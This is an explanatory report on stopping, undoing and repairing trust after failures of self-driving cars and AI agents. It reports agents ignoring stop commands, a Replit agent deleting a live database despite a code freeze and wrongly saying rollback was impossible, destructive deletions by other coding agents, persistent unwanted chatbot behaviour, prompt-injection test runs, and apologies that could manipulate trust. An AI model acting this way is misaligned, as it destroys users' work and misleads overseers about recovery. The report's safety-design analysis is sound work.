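*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes how six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. According to the report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed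 on 25 June.

The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and slow down if the car might be in one. Slowing down is sensible when the car is unsure, since stopping abruptly among workers and machinery may create a new danger and maintaining speed certainly does. But the cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

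Two of the autumn incidents led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state imposed the ban on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere but kept testing with specialists behind the wheel. California will lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

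Waymo kept its self-driving cars off freeways as an interim remedy in a recall of 4,488 cars, and it is still working on a permanent one, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This fallback works even though the software can't tell when it is wrong. City rides continue, though passengers lose some speed. The weakness is that people had to notice the problem across the fleet first, and the cars had been driving into closed freeway lanes for months.

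Waymo's second recall that day concerned cars that stop but don't stay stopped. A car had followed an officer's hand signals at an intersection, then something briefly hid the officer from view and there was a collision. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar problem in an earlier recall, in which cars stopped for a school bus and set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In November 2026, the regulator began investigating whether that fix had worked, since most of the known violations came after it. A system has to obey a stop order until someone lifts it or the reason for it has clearly gone, even if it loses sight of the person who gave it.

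Waymo's safety record is good despite these failures. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and reports 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries in San Francisco. No one reported a collision or injury in the closed-lane incidents. The comparisons with human drivers are Waymo's own, but the differences are large, and a Waymo is probably much safer for an ordinary trip.

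Crash rates are a poor measure of fallback, however, because they don't count delays, such as a robotaxi holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes. They also average over many ordinary miles, which obscures a blackout that affects hundreds of cars on one evening. Human drivers make more errors at dark signals, but they don't all stop and wait for help from the same 70 people.

### Stopping a software agent

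Summer Yue saw her OpenClaw agent deleting her email and had time to react. According to Wang and colleagues, she repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop, but none of the commands worked, so she had to end the program on her computer.

A typed stop command has to pass through several stages before it works. The software has to deliver it, and some agents don't receive new messages until they finish the current step. The model then has to interpret it as an order to stop everything and prioritize it over the task. Even then, any deletions the agent has already sent will go ahead. The public accounts don't establish which stage failed for Yue, but every stage depended on the system that was already malfunctioning.

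Wang and colleagues also find that when people in their incidents regained control, they mostly did so from outside the system. The interface they used to give the agent instructions could not halt it. In one case, police entered a flat to unplug a smart speaker that was playing music at full volume. In others, people used a second device or called in an administrator.

A working stop therefore needs a separate channel outside the conversation that the person can reach from wherever they are likely to be. For Yue, that would have been a button on her phone. The San Francisco hotline shows that the channel also needs its own capacity, so that stop requests don't queue behind the agent's ordinary traffic.

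The halt also has to be *enforced outside the model*, because a faulty model may ignore or misread the order. Ending the program, as Yue did, works if the agent runs in one place, but helpers it has passed work to and tasks it has scheduled may still run. It is safer to have the mail server or booking system refuse every further request from the agent and its helpers. This works whatever the model does, but it can interrupt the agent between two steps that belong together. One solution is to give the agent a few seconds to reach a safe stopping point before a separate program cuts off access.

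After stopping the AI, the person needs a record of which steps are complete and which are pending. Suppose a clinic receptionist stops an agent while it is moving the fifteenth of 24 patients to a new slot. If the agent cancels each old slot before booking the new one, that patient may have no appointment.

| Patients | Old slot | New slot | Text | What the receptionist has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
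| 1–14 | Cancelled | Booked | Sent | Check that the moves were right |
| 15 | Cancelled | Not booked | Not sent | Find a slot at once |
| 16–24 | Still booked | Not booked | Not sent | Move them by hand if the doctor really will be away |

Without the record, patient 15 is easy to miss. A program outside the model should write the record, noting each step before it starts and again when it ends, because an agent's own summary may be as wrong as its actions. In the table's example, stopping would be less dangerous if the agent booked the new slot before cancelling the old one, because a stop between the two steps would leave the patient with two appointments instead of none.

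Pending steps matter most when they involve other people. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications company whose incident-management bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. Stopping the bot doesn't call back a technician who is already on the road, so someone has to know whom to call.

An organisation can easily check whether a stop works by pressing it during a harmless task. Staff also need practice using it. Yue's weeks with a test inbox would have been a good opportunity for both.

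### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output, and can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". Providers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. A stop button that leaves a patient without an appointment would arguably not meet the safe-state requirement. The article sets no time limit for the halt and doesn't require it to work without the model's cooperation.

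Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from their interaction with people. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the article doesn't explicitly require a fail-safe plan.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Yue's email assistant would probably not count as high-risk. Cars are largely outside both articles because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval rules.

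## Undoing what an AI has done

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose the clinic's receptionist realises at noon that the agent cleared the wrong day at nine. The receptionist can probably move the bookings back, but 24 people have received a text with a new date, and some will have arranged time off work around it. Undoing an AI's work can mean restoring the AI's memory, restoring the data it changed, or making up for its effects on people outside the system, and doing one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

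### Memory, data and the outside world

An agent's internal state consists of the conversation so far, its notes and its plan. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) explains that software can always cut this state back to an earlier point, because it is only stored text. Changes the agent has made elsewhere are harder to reverse. If a system keeps earlier versions of its data, a *rollback* can restore one of them. If nothing can erase the effect, somebody has to take a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the old one, such as issuing a refund or sending a second message that corrects the first.

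Restoring only the agent's memory can make things worse. If the clinic returns the agent to its state at nine o'clock, the agent has no record of the texts it has sent since then and may send them all again. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching the same identifier to every retry, so the receiving system can recognise a repeat. But *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes research showing that a restored agent may write its request slightly differently, so the receiving system treats it as new and may, for example, make a payment twice. The remedy is to keep a separate record of irreversible actions and give the restored agent the recorded result instead of letting it act again.

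Zhai and colleagues argue that a more capable model can't remove the difficulty of undoing an action, since planning can't unsend an email. This follows almost directly from their definition of an irreversible action, but it is useful because it means designers have to change the tools or the order of the work. They can add a cancel function, for instance, or leave the irreversible steps until last. The clinic's agent could move all the bookings, wait for the receptionist to check them, and only then send the texts.

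They also propose a rule for how far back to go when a user changes the instructions partway through. The agent returns to just before the earliest step that both conflicts with the new instructions and can't simply be reversed. In tests with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting again, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps.

### Transactions and sagas

A *database transaction* is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. The database treats the changes as provisional until the program *commits* them, and discards them all if something goes wrong first. For example, the clinic's agent can cancel a patient's old slot and book the new one in a single transaction. If the agent stops between the two steps, the database discards the cancellation and the patient keeps the old slot.

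Once a transaction is committed, however, the database can no longer discard its changes. Transactions also become impractical when a task is slow or involves several organisations, because each database may have to lock its records until the whole task finishes. An airline, for example, is unlikely to lock a seat for an hour while a customer's AI agent compares hotels.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *sagas* for long tasks of this kind. A saga divides the task into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$, each of which is a small transaction that commits by itself. Every step has a compensating action, $C_1, \dots, C_n$. If the first *k* steps succeed and the next one fails, the system runs

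$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_k, C_k, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

To undo a task with several steps, the system compensates for each completed step in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The result is only roughly the same as if the task had never started. If the system cancels a flight the AI booked, for example, the airline may keep a cancellation fee, and another customer may have found the flight full in the meantime. A compensating action can also fail, which leaves the task half undone.

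### Compensating for an agent's actions

A programmer who writes a saga knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a program that sits between the agent and its tools and builds the list of steps while the agent works.

1. It logs each call to a tool before the call runs, then records the result.
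2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, it waits and tries again.
3. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
4. If that fails too, it works out from the log which calls depended on which, and compensates for the dependent ones first.
5. It tells the agent what failed and what it has undone, so the agent can decide what to do next.

Their example is an agent that books a trip. With some details added, it might go like this.

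| Step | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a flight that arrives on 3 June | Succeeds, reference F1 |
| 2 | Book a hotel from 3 June | Succeeds, reference H1 |
| 3 | Book a car | Fails |
| 4 | Try the same car firm again | Fails |
| 5 | Try another car firm | Fails |
| 6 | Cancel hotel booking H1 | Succeeds |
| 7 | Cancel flight booking F1 | Succeeds, less a £50 fee |

RAC cancels the hotel first because its dates depended on the flight. It takes the two booking references from the log, so the agent doesn't have to remember them. The traveller loses £50 and has no trip, but that is much better than paying for a flight and hotel they can't use.

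But perhaps they could have used them. RAC currently undoes everything, even if the traveller would have been happy to take a bus from the airport. Perera and colleagues reply that a partial rollback is unlikely to help once retries and alternatives have failed. That may be true of the task as the agent understands it, but people often accept less than they first asked for. An approval point before step 6 would let the traveller choose whether to keep a partial result.

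The team compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with written instructions to recover from failures, and SagaLLM, an earlier system that uses a model to plan the task and its compensations in advance. On customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, about as often as SagaLLM, while the ordinary agent succeeded 45% to 90% of the time. Because declining a task without leaving side effects could also count as success, the telecoms results are more informative. RAC fully completed 99% of those tasks and SagaLLM only 2%, though RAC used more computing. The team reports that on complex problems overall, RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery methods based on language models, in both time and the amount of text processed.

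The team also wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded, first with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.4.

| Task | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines break down for good | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
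| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The last task tests undoing most clearly, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. RAC did this twice with the weaker model and never with the stronger one. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and the team had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run. Still, the results give little reason to rely on RAC for undoing several steps, at least as tested.

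RAC's method of finding compensating actions may be a weakness. A developer can list them, for example by pairing "book flight" with "cancel flight". In most of the tests, though, RAC used a language model to work out the pairs, so an error by that model could make the recovery fail.

RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if RAC can't find a compensating action for that tool. Suppose the agent had also emailed a friend to say when the flight would arrive. No tool can unsend the email, so RAC treats it as harmless, and the friend goes to the airport for nothing. The team made this assumption because raising an error for every such tool would block harmless ones, such as a command that prints text on the screen, which has no compensating action either. They suggest that a later version could ask the user or a model whether the tool has side effects. It would be safer to have developers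 mark the harmless tools and to treat all others as possibly harmful.

### Deciding in advance what can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes software that sorts every action into one of five classes before the agent takes it. The software treats an unrecognised tool as irreversible unless it has trusted information to the contrary.

| Class | Meaning | Example at the clinic | Suggested rule |
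|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a referral letter | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put everything back exactly | Editing a private draft after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known action offsets the effect at a limited cost | Booking a taxi with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
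| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a doctor's access to the system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can take the effect back | Texting a patient | Never act without explicit authorisation |

They set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever is undoing the action must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change. When the clinic's agent moves a booking, the first two conditions are met if the booking system keeps the old date and lets the agent edit it. The third is met until the text message goes out, so delaying the messages by ten minutes keeps every move fully restorable for that time.

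With AI help, researchers gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. They labelled 333 as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. If the labels are right, more than half of the tools that have any effect can do something irreversible.

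The labels need more work, however. Sufi reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, and agreed with the draft label on only 75. Sufi put another 67 in a class that is harder to undo, and six in an easier one. The worst disagreement was over the "restorable" label, where Sufi agreed with the draft on only one of 31 tools. The suggested rule would let an agent use tools with that label without asking.

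This check wasn't independent, since Sufi is one of the two authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Some of the disagreement also comes from unclear definitions, such as whether an automatic notification counts as disclosure. An organisation could reasonably borrow the five classes, but it should work out the labels for its own systems.

A classification like this did not reduce the number of approval requests when Waghmare and Sufi applied their software to 2,158 recorded runs of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, the software would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before any change. Saving copies of private files first would have removed one of those requests. Most of the changes in these runs were probably of kinds that need approval under either rule.

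The other 949 runs contained planted malicious instructions. In 29 of them, the attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action. Their software would have asked for permission before all 29 actions, and the simple rule before 18. But the whole difference came from treating web page visits as a possible data leak, so the result is weak evidence for the five classes. Nobody reran the agents, so the study can't show whether people would have refused permission.

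### When restoring a copy erases later work

Restoring an old copy can do new damage. Suppose the clinic's agent edits a patient leaflet at 9:05 and gets the opening hours wrong. At 10:00, a colleague adds a warning about the car park. At 11:00, the receptionist notices the wrong hours and restores the copy from 9:00, which also removes the warning.

| Version of the leaflet | Opening hours | Car park warning |
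|---|---|---|
| 9:00, before the agent's edit | 8 to 6 | Not yet written |
| 9:05, after the agent's edit | 8 to 8 (wrong) | Not yet written |
| 10:00, after the colleague's edit | 8 to 8 (wrong) | Present |
| 11:00, if the receptionist restores the 9:00 copy | 8 to 6 | Lost |
| 11:00, if the receptionist uses a three-way merge | 8 to 6 | Present |

A *three-way merge* compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it, and now, so it can remove the agent's change and leave everyone else's. Waghmare and Sufi tested this method and restoring the whole file on four small text files. Restoring the whole file erased a colleague's later work every time. The merge kept that work every time the colleague had edited a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge made no change and left the decision to a person, which is sensible because no program can tell which words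 the colleague would want to keep.

They found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a test that compared only those two states would have passed. It is safer to reverse a change only if the value is still the one the agent wrote. For example, the clinic's system could move a patient back from the 28th to the 14th only if the booking is still on the 28th. In the tests, this check protected a later change to the same record.

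An undo command can also reverse the wrong change. In the version-tracking program Git, the agent saved a set of changes, and then a colleague saved another. "Undo the last change" removed the colleague's changes from the project's current history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk.

Actions with the same name can also differ in how reversible they are. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, they could recover the text by reopening the tab in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. They couldn't recover text from a rich-text editor in any of the three. These were small tests on invented files, with one person or program making changes at a time, so undoing actions is likely to be harder in real systems with many simultaneous users.

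People need to know what an undo will restore before they use it. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an interface that previews a rollback by listing the steps it would reverse and marking the effects it can't undo automatically. TaskVM restored the earlier state in only four of six trials. Two ordinary agents using the same model restored it in none of their eight trials, but neither had a restore function, so the comparison mainly shows that agents need one.

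### How rare rollback is

Few works on agents that keep information between sessions cover rollback. Ding and colleagues coded 435 such works by what they cover. Of these, 269 covered retrieving stored information, but only 27 included any way to roll something back, making rollback the rarest capability in the survey. Even that count may overstate the field's progress, because it combines restoring an agent's memory, undoing a half-finished task and reversing an effect on the outside world, which is rarer still.

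The share rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026, so interest is growing. But the survey found no work reporting how often recovery succeeds after an agent's stored information has gone wrong, or what recovery costs. Perera and colleagues measure both, but for tasks that fail partway through.

Bad information in an agent's memory is a harder problem because the agent may have acted on it for weeks. Suppose the clinic's agent wrongly notes that a doctor never works on Tuesdays. Deleting the note doesn't correct the bookings the agent has already made, and the same claim may survive in a summary it wrote later. To find and fix those bookings, the clinic needs a record that links each booking to the notes the agent used to make it. Ding and colleagues looked at the published controls of several commercial assistants and found that users can often view and delete memories, but can rarely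 see what the assistant has done because of them.

The survey counts research papers, so it doesn't show how many commercial products offer rollback. Some do, although the agents in those products may have no information that rollback is available.

### Replit and Antigravity

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent described the deletion as destroying "months of work in seconds".

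In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had also called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried a rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote.

The agent's claim contradicted Replit's own documentation, which The Stack quotes as saying that a rollback covers "any database changes". According to the same passage, a rollback also discards the user's own edits since the chosen point, so it had the same drawback as restoring the old leaflet.

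Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known better, he would have challenged the agent's account. An agent's statement about recovery may be wrong, and it often comes from the same model that has just misjudged the situation. Someone wrongly told that recovery is impossible could give up or start rebuilding over data they could have saved. Wrongly telling people that an action can be undone is more dangerous, because they may hear it before they approve the action. People should check either claim against the documentation or ask the provider. PocketOS, for example, got its data back from copies that its hosting company held at another site.

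Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and working on a mode that limits the agent to planning. The separation is probably the most valuable change, since it would have kept this error from reaching the live data.

Later that year, a photographer in Greece had a similar accident with Google's coding tool Antigravity, but couldn't undo it. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the photographer, Tassos M., was making a program to sort photographs by rating. The agent tried to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files, but ran the command on the whole drive. This was a slip, since the plan was fine and only the target was wrong.

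AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* gives the deletion command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. The "/s" deletes every folder inside the target, and the "/q" stops Windows from asking for confirmation. The command also bypasses the Recycle Bin. The user, Tassos, had Turbo mode on, which lets the agent run commands without approval, so neither the agent nor Windows asked for confirmation before the mistaken deletion.

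TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the agent suggested recovery software, but the developer, Tassos, couldn't recover the files with it. He had copies of most of them on another drive. A tool could prevent most of this damage by moving files to a folder that the agent can't empty instead of deleting them, so that the user could restore them in a minute.

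A copy kept elsewhere, in the storage service Dropbox, also saved the work of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire ...* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of his lecture notes and his current syllabus when he wanted only new page numbers. A synchronised folder normally copies deletions too, so it works as a backup only if the provider keeps deleted files for long enough and the agent can't erase them there.

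### Testing recovery

Tassos and Baude didn't find out whether they could recover their files until they had lost them. An organisation can find out earlier by simulating a loss and trying to recover the files.

1. Log in with the agent's own credentials and try to delete the backup. The attempt should fail.
2. Restore the backup to a separate machine, without the agent's help.
3. Record how long this takes and how much recent work is missing.
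4. Have someone who knows the data open it and check some recent records, since a restore can finish without errors and still produce an incomplete database.

The organisation also has to decide how long to keep its backups. If it makes one every *b* days and an error can go unnoticed for *d* days, the newest clean copy may be as old as *b* + *d* by the time anyone needs it. It should therefore keep each copy for a period *k* with

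$$k \geq b + d$$

If the clinic backs up its bookings every night and a wrongly delayed referral can go unnoticed for 30 days, it needs to keep each copy for at least 31 days. With only two weeks of backups, every copy would contain the error. To recover, the clinic should take only the affected records from the old copy and compare them with the current ones, because restoring the whole copy over the live system would erase a month of bookings. A good test therefore has a colleague make a legitimate change after the staged error, and it passes only if the recovery removes the error without losing that change.

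For tasks with several steps, testers can make each step fail in turn and check what remains in place. The trip needs one test each for a failed flight, hotel and car booking, plus tests for failed cancellations. Testers should also run each compensating action twice, to check that a retry after a lost connection doesn't refund the same customer twice. If the software can restore the agent's memory, they should restore it after the agent has sent a message to a test address, and check that the agent doesn't send another.

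Regular restore tests give an estimate of *r*, the repair rate in the failure-rate formula, but it takes many tests to justify much confidence in that estimate. Even after 20 successful restores in a row, the true rate of failed restores could be as high as about 14% (the 95% upper limit). Staged losses are also probably easier to recover from than real ones.

A text or a payment may be impossible to reverse, but staff can still practise finding out quickly who received what. At the clinic, that means listing the 24 patients with their old and new dates and whether each has replied, so that someone can start by ringing those with the earliest appointments.

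## Repairing understanding and trust after a failure

After the receptionist restores the 24 bookings, the agent may still misunderstand its task and could make the same error next week. The receptionist also has to decide how far to trust it the next time a doctor takes a day off. The patients, who never used the agent, need somebody to make amends to them.

### Repair in a conversation

People fix misunderstandings all the time, usually within seconds. Someone signals trouble, the speakers work out where it came from, one of them corrects it, and both confirm that they now agree. Researchers who study conversation call this *repair*. Suppose a receptionist asks a colleague to move Mrs Khan to Thursday, and the colleague says that Mrs Khan came in yesterday. The receptionist realises that the clinic has two patients of that name and says which one they meant, and the colleague repeats her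 full name and the new date. Wang and colleagues note that speakers prefer whoever caused the trouble to correct it. This makes sense, because only the receptionist knows which Mrs Khan they meant.

Because an AI agent can be sycophantic, its apology and new answer don't confirm that it has understood the correction. It is better for the agent to restate the task in enough detail to expose any error. For example, an agent rescheduling an appointment could give the patient's full name, date of birth, and old and new appointment times.

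Models can also keep failing after a user objects or tries to correct them. Users of the companion chatbot Replika reported that it kept making sexual advances after they had rejected them. When a journalist questioned Microsoft's Bing Chat about its earlier errors, its replies became hostile and included more false accusations against him. Another journalist spent two hours in February 2023 trying to steer Bing back to ordinary searches, and Microsoft eventually capped the length of sessions to address the problem. Incident records like these don't show how often today's models recover, and the Bing cases are old.

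A model rereads the conversation, including its own errors, each time it answers. If two corrections haven't worked, it is probably quicker for the user to start a new conversation with the right facts in the first message than to keep correcting the model.

### When the error is an action

Repair is easy in conversation because only someone's beliefs need correcting. Once the agent has acted, every step of the repair is harder.

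| Step | The agent tells the receptionist the wrong date | The agent has moved a patient to the wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Signal trouble | The receptionist says the date looks wrong | The patient may notice first, and can't talk to the agent |
| Locate the source | They reread the conversation | Someone compares the instruction, the log and the booking |
| Correct it | The agent gives the right date | Someone moves the booking back, if the slot is still free, and texts the patient |
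| Confirm | Both agree on the date | The booking system shows the right date and the patient replies |

In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent trying out a booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When the user asked it to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. By then the user and the agent understood each other, so they had repaired the conversation, but the member, who wasn't part of it, had still lost the place.

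### Three principles and the evidence for them

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 papers and derives 14 principles that extend the 2019 guidelines to agents. Three of them concern failures and recommend sharing the work of repair, fitting the recovery to the type of failure, and both acknowledging and explaining the mistake, though the evidence for these three is uneven.

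The advice to share the work comes mainly from one experiment, by Mina Foosherian and colleagues, on chatbots that fail to understand a user's phrasing. The chatbot can learn the user's wording, the user can learn the chatbot's, or each can adapt to the other. Users liked sharing the effort best and doing all the adapting themselves least. But a preference doesn't show which method fixes more misunderstandings, and wording is less of a problem for language models than it was for older chatbots. Sharing the work seems more useful when each side has information the other lacks. After the wrong-day error, the receptionist knows which day they meant, and the agent can list everyone it moved.

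More studies support fitting the recovery to the failure, though they mostly show that failures differ in their effects. In one, agents that repeated themselves or asked for clarification seemed less intelligent, and agents with poor turn-taking were less likeable. Incoherent replies could make an agent more likeable, perhaps because people found them funny. A study using a collaborative game found that failing to act reduced trust in an agent less than acting wrongly did. People may forgive omissions more easily partly because they are harder to see. These studies don't show which recovery suits which failure, and the finding about omissions could even mislead the clinic, where a patient may come to more harm if the agent fails to rebook them than if it rebooks them clumsily.

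The advice to combine explanation and acknowledgement has the most direct support. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which explaining the failure helped people understand it, expressing regret helped repair the relationship, and doing both worked best.

Many of the 106 papers predate agents built on language models. Zhu and colleagues reply that the principles describe the relationship between people and agents, whatever the technology. That is plausible for the general advice, but less so for effect sizes. They also searched only one database, for papers with "human-agent", or both "agent" and "design", in the title. This search would miss much of the research on trust in robots.

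### What apologies achieve

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists up to six parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise to do better and a request for forgiveness. Experiments on trust repair typically have a robot fail, respond in one of these ways or deny responsibility, and then ask people how much they trust it.

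The best summary of research on trust repair is a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert. It covers 22 studies with 3,763 participants, and each study included a group that got no repair. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect was small, which Esterwood calls "so small that it's not practically meaningful". *AI Apology* (2024), an earlier and broader review, found some support for including an explanation in an apology but no consensus.

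How well an explanation repairs trust also depends on why the failure happened. *Trust Violations Due to Error or Choice* (2025) found that explaining an error restored people's view of their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a deliberate choice restored only their view of the partner's ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial caused more discomfort than either an apology or compensation.

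Promises to improve are riskier because the system may fail again. One experiment found that such a promise raised trust more than an explanation did. But *Robot Broken Promise?* found that when a robot promised to improve and then failed again, trust was significantly lower than when it had given a general apology. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective response to repeated failures.

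Esterwood and Robert also tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises over three failures, with 240 participants according to Kowatek's *Trust in robots by humans can have its limits*. None of the four fully restored trust. Robert compares the result to "three strikes and you're out" in the University of Michigan's account of the study. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the robot kept failing, so trust may not have had time to recover between failures. It also seems sensible that participants didn't fully trust a robot again just because it apologised well after failing three times.

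### A robot that knows it has failed

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied whether it helps if a robot shows that it knows it has failed. They had 54 people each solve six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The researchers made the robot fail in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding something.

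Each participant saw the robot fail three times and react differently each time. It ignored one failure. After another, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any fixes. After the remaining one, it said exactly what had gone wrong, apologised and corrected the misplaced or dropped piece itself.

Average trust in the robot fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure. After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, people trusted the robot significantly more if it acknowledged the failure than if it ignored it. They did not trust it significantly less after a vague apology, which left the repair to them, than after a full explanation with a correction. After a freeze, which needed no repair, the robot's reaction made no significant difference to trust.

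The robot repeated the same failure three times for 18 participants, while the other 36 saw three different failures. According to the paper's abstract, repeating the same failure did less damage to trust, but the study found no significant difference in trust. After the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds rated the robot as less intelligent than people who had seen the same one twice, but this difference was gone after the third. Only six people saw each failure repeated, so the study could easily have missed a real effect on trust.

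### Trust that matches performance

Apologizing for a failure does not make a robot more reliable at gripping objects. If the apology restores people's trust anyway, they may rely on the robot when they should be checking it.

Whether this does harm depends on how much the person trusted the agent beforehand. Suppose checking one of the agent's bookings takes two minutes and always reveals any error, and an uncaught error wastes 20 minutes. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10%.

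| | Agent is wrong 20% of the time | Agent is wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per booking with checks | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Average cost per booking without checks | 4 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| If an apology persuades the receptionist to stop checking | They lose 2 minutes per booking | They save 1.6 minutes per booking |

The same apology is therefore harmful from the first agent but useful from the second, which the receptionist distrusted too much after one dramatic failure. If researchers count any rise in trust as a success, their experiment can't distinguish these cases. Muravyov and Cila (2026) make a related complaint in *Designing with Fallibility*, that researchers often treat robot failure as a means of improving performance, usability or trust. They also cite a warning about designers who stage mistakes for a hidden purpose, which is tempting if some mistakes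 make a robot more likeable.

The tangram study gives the objection some support. To measure trust, Tabatabaei and colleagues asked people how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed. People rated the robot with the vague apology higher than the silent one, even though it failed just as often and left the person to fix the result. Part of the higher rating was deserved, because a robot that reports its failures lets people know when to check its work. But the apology didn't make the robot more consistent. The researchers didn't measure whether people then checked its work less, so the study shows higher trust but not over-reliance.

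An experiment described in *When Robots Say No* measured whether people followed a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency. Fewer people followed when the robot tried to repair trust just after violating it than when it tried during the emergency. The timing presumably didn't affect how well the robot could navigate, but it did affect how many people relied on it.

The explanation that repairs the most trust may not be the true one. In another experiment that paper describes, blaming a failure on outside factors repaired the most trust, and attributing it to a lack of integrity repaired the least. A company that chose its explanations by their effect on trust would therefore blame outside factors whatever the real cause. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* also warns that explanations can increase misplaced confidence.

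The small average effect in the meta-analysis is somewhat reassuring, since an apology that barely raises trust can't cause much over-reliance. But those studies involved robots, and a chatbot that can tailor a fluent apology to each user may be more persuasive.

An apology is safest when it specifies where people should trust the system less. After misreading a referral, the clinic's agent could report that it had mistaken a handwritten "2 weeks" for "12 weeks" and had corrected the appointment date, and that someone should check the nine other handwritten letters it had read that week. The receptionist would then check those letters, not the typed ones. A separate program should supply the list of letters. This fits an experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, in which people coped better with errors that followed a pattern than with random ones.

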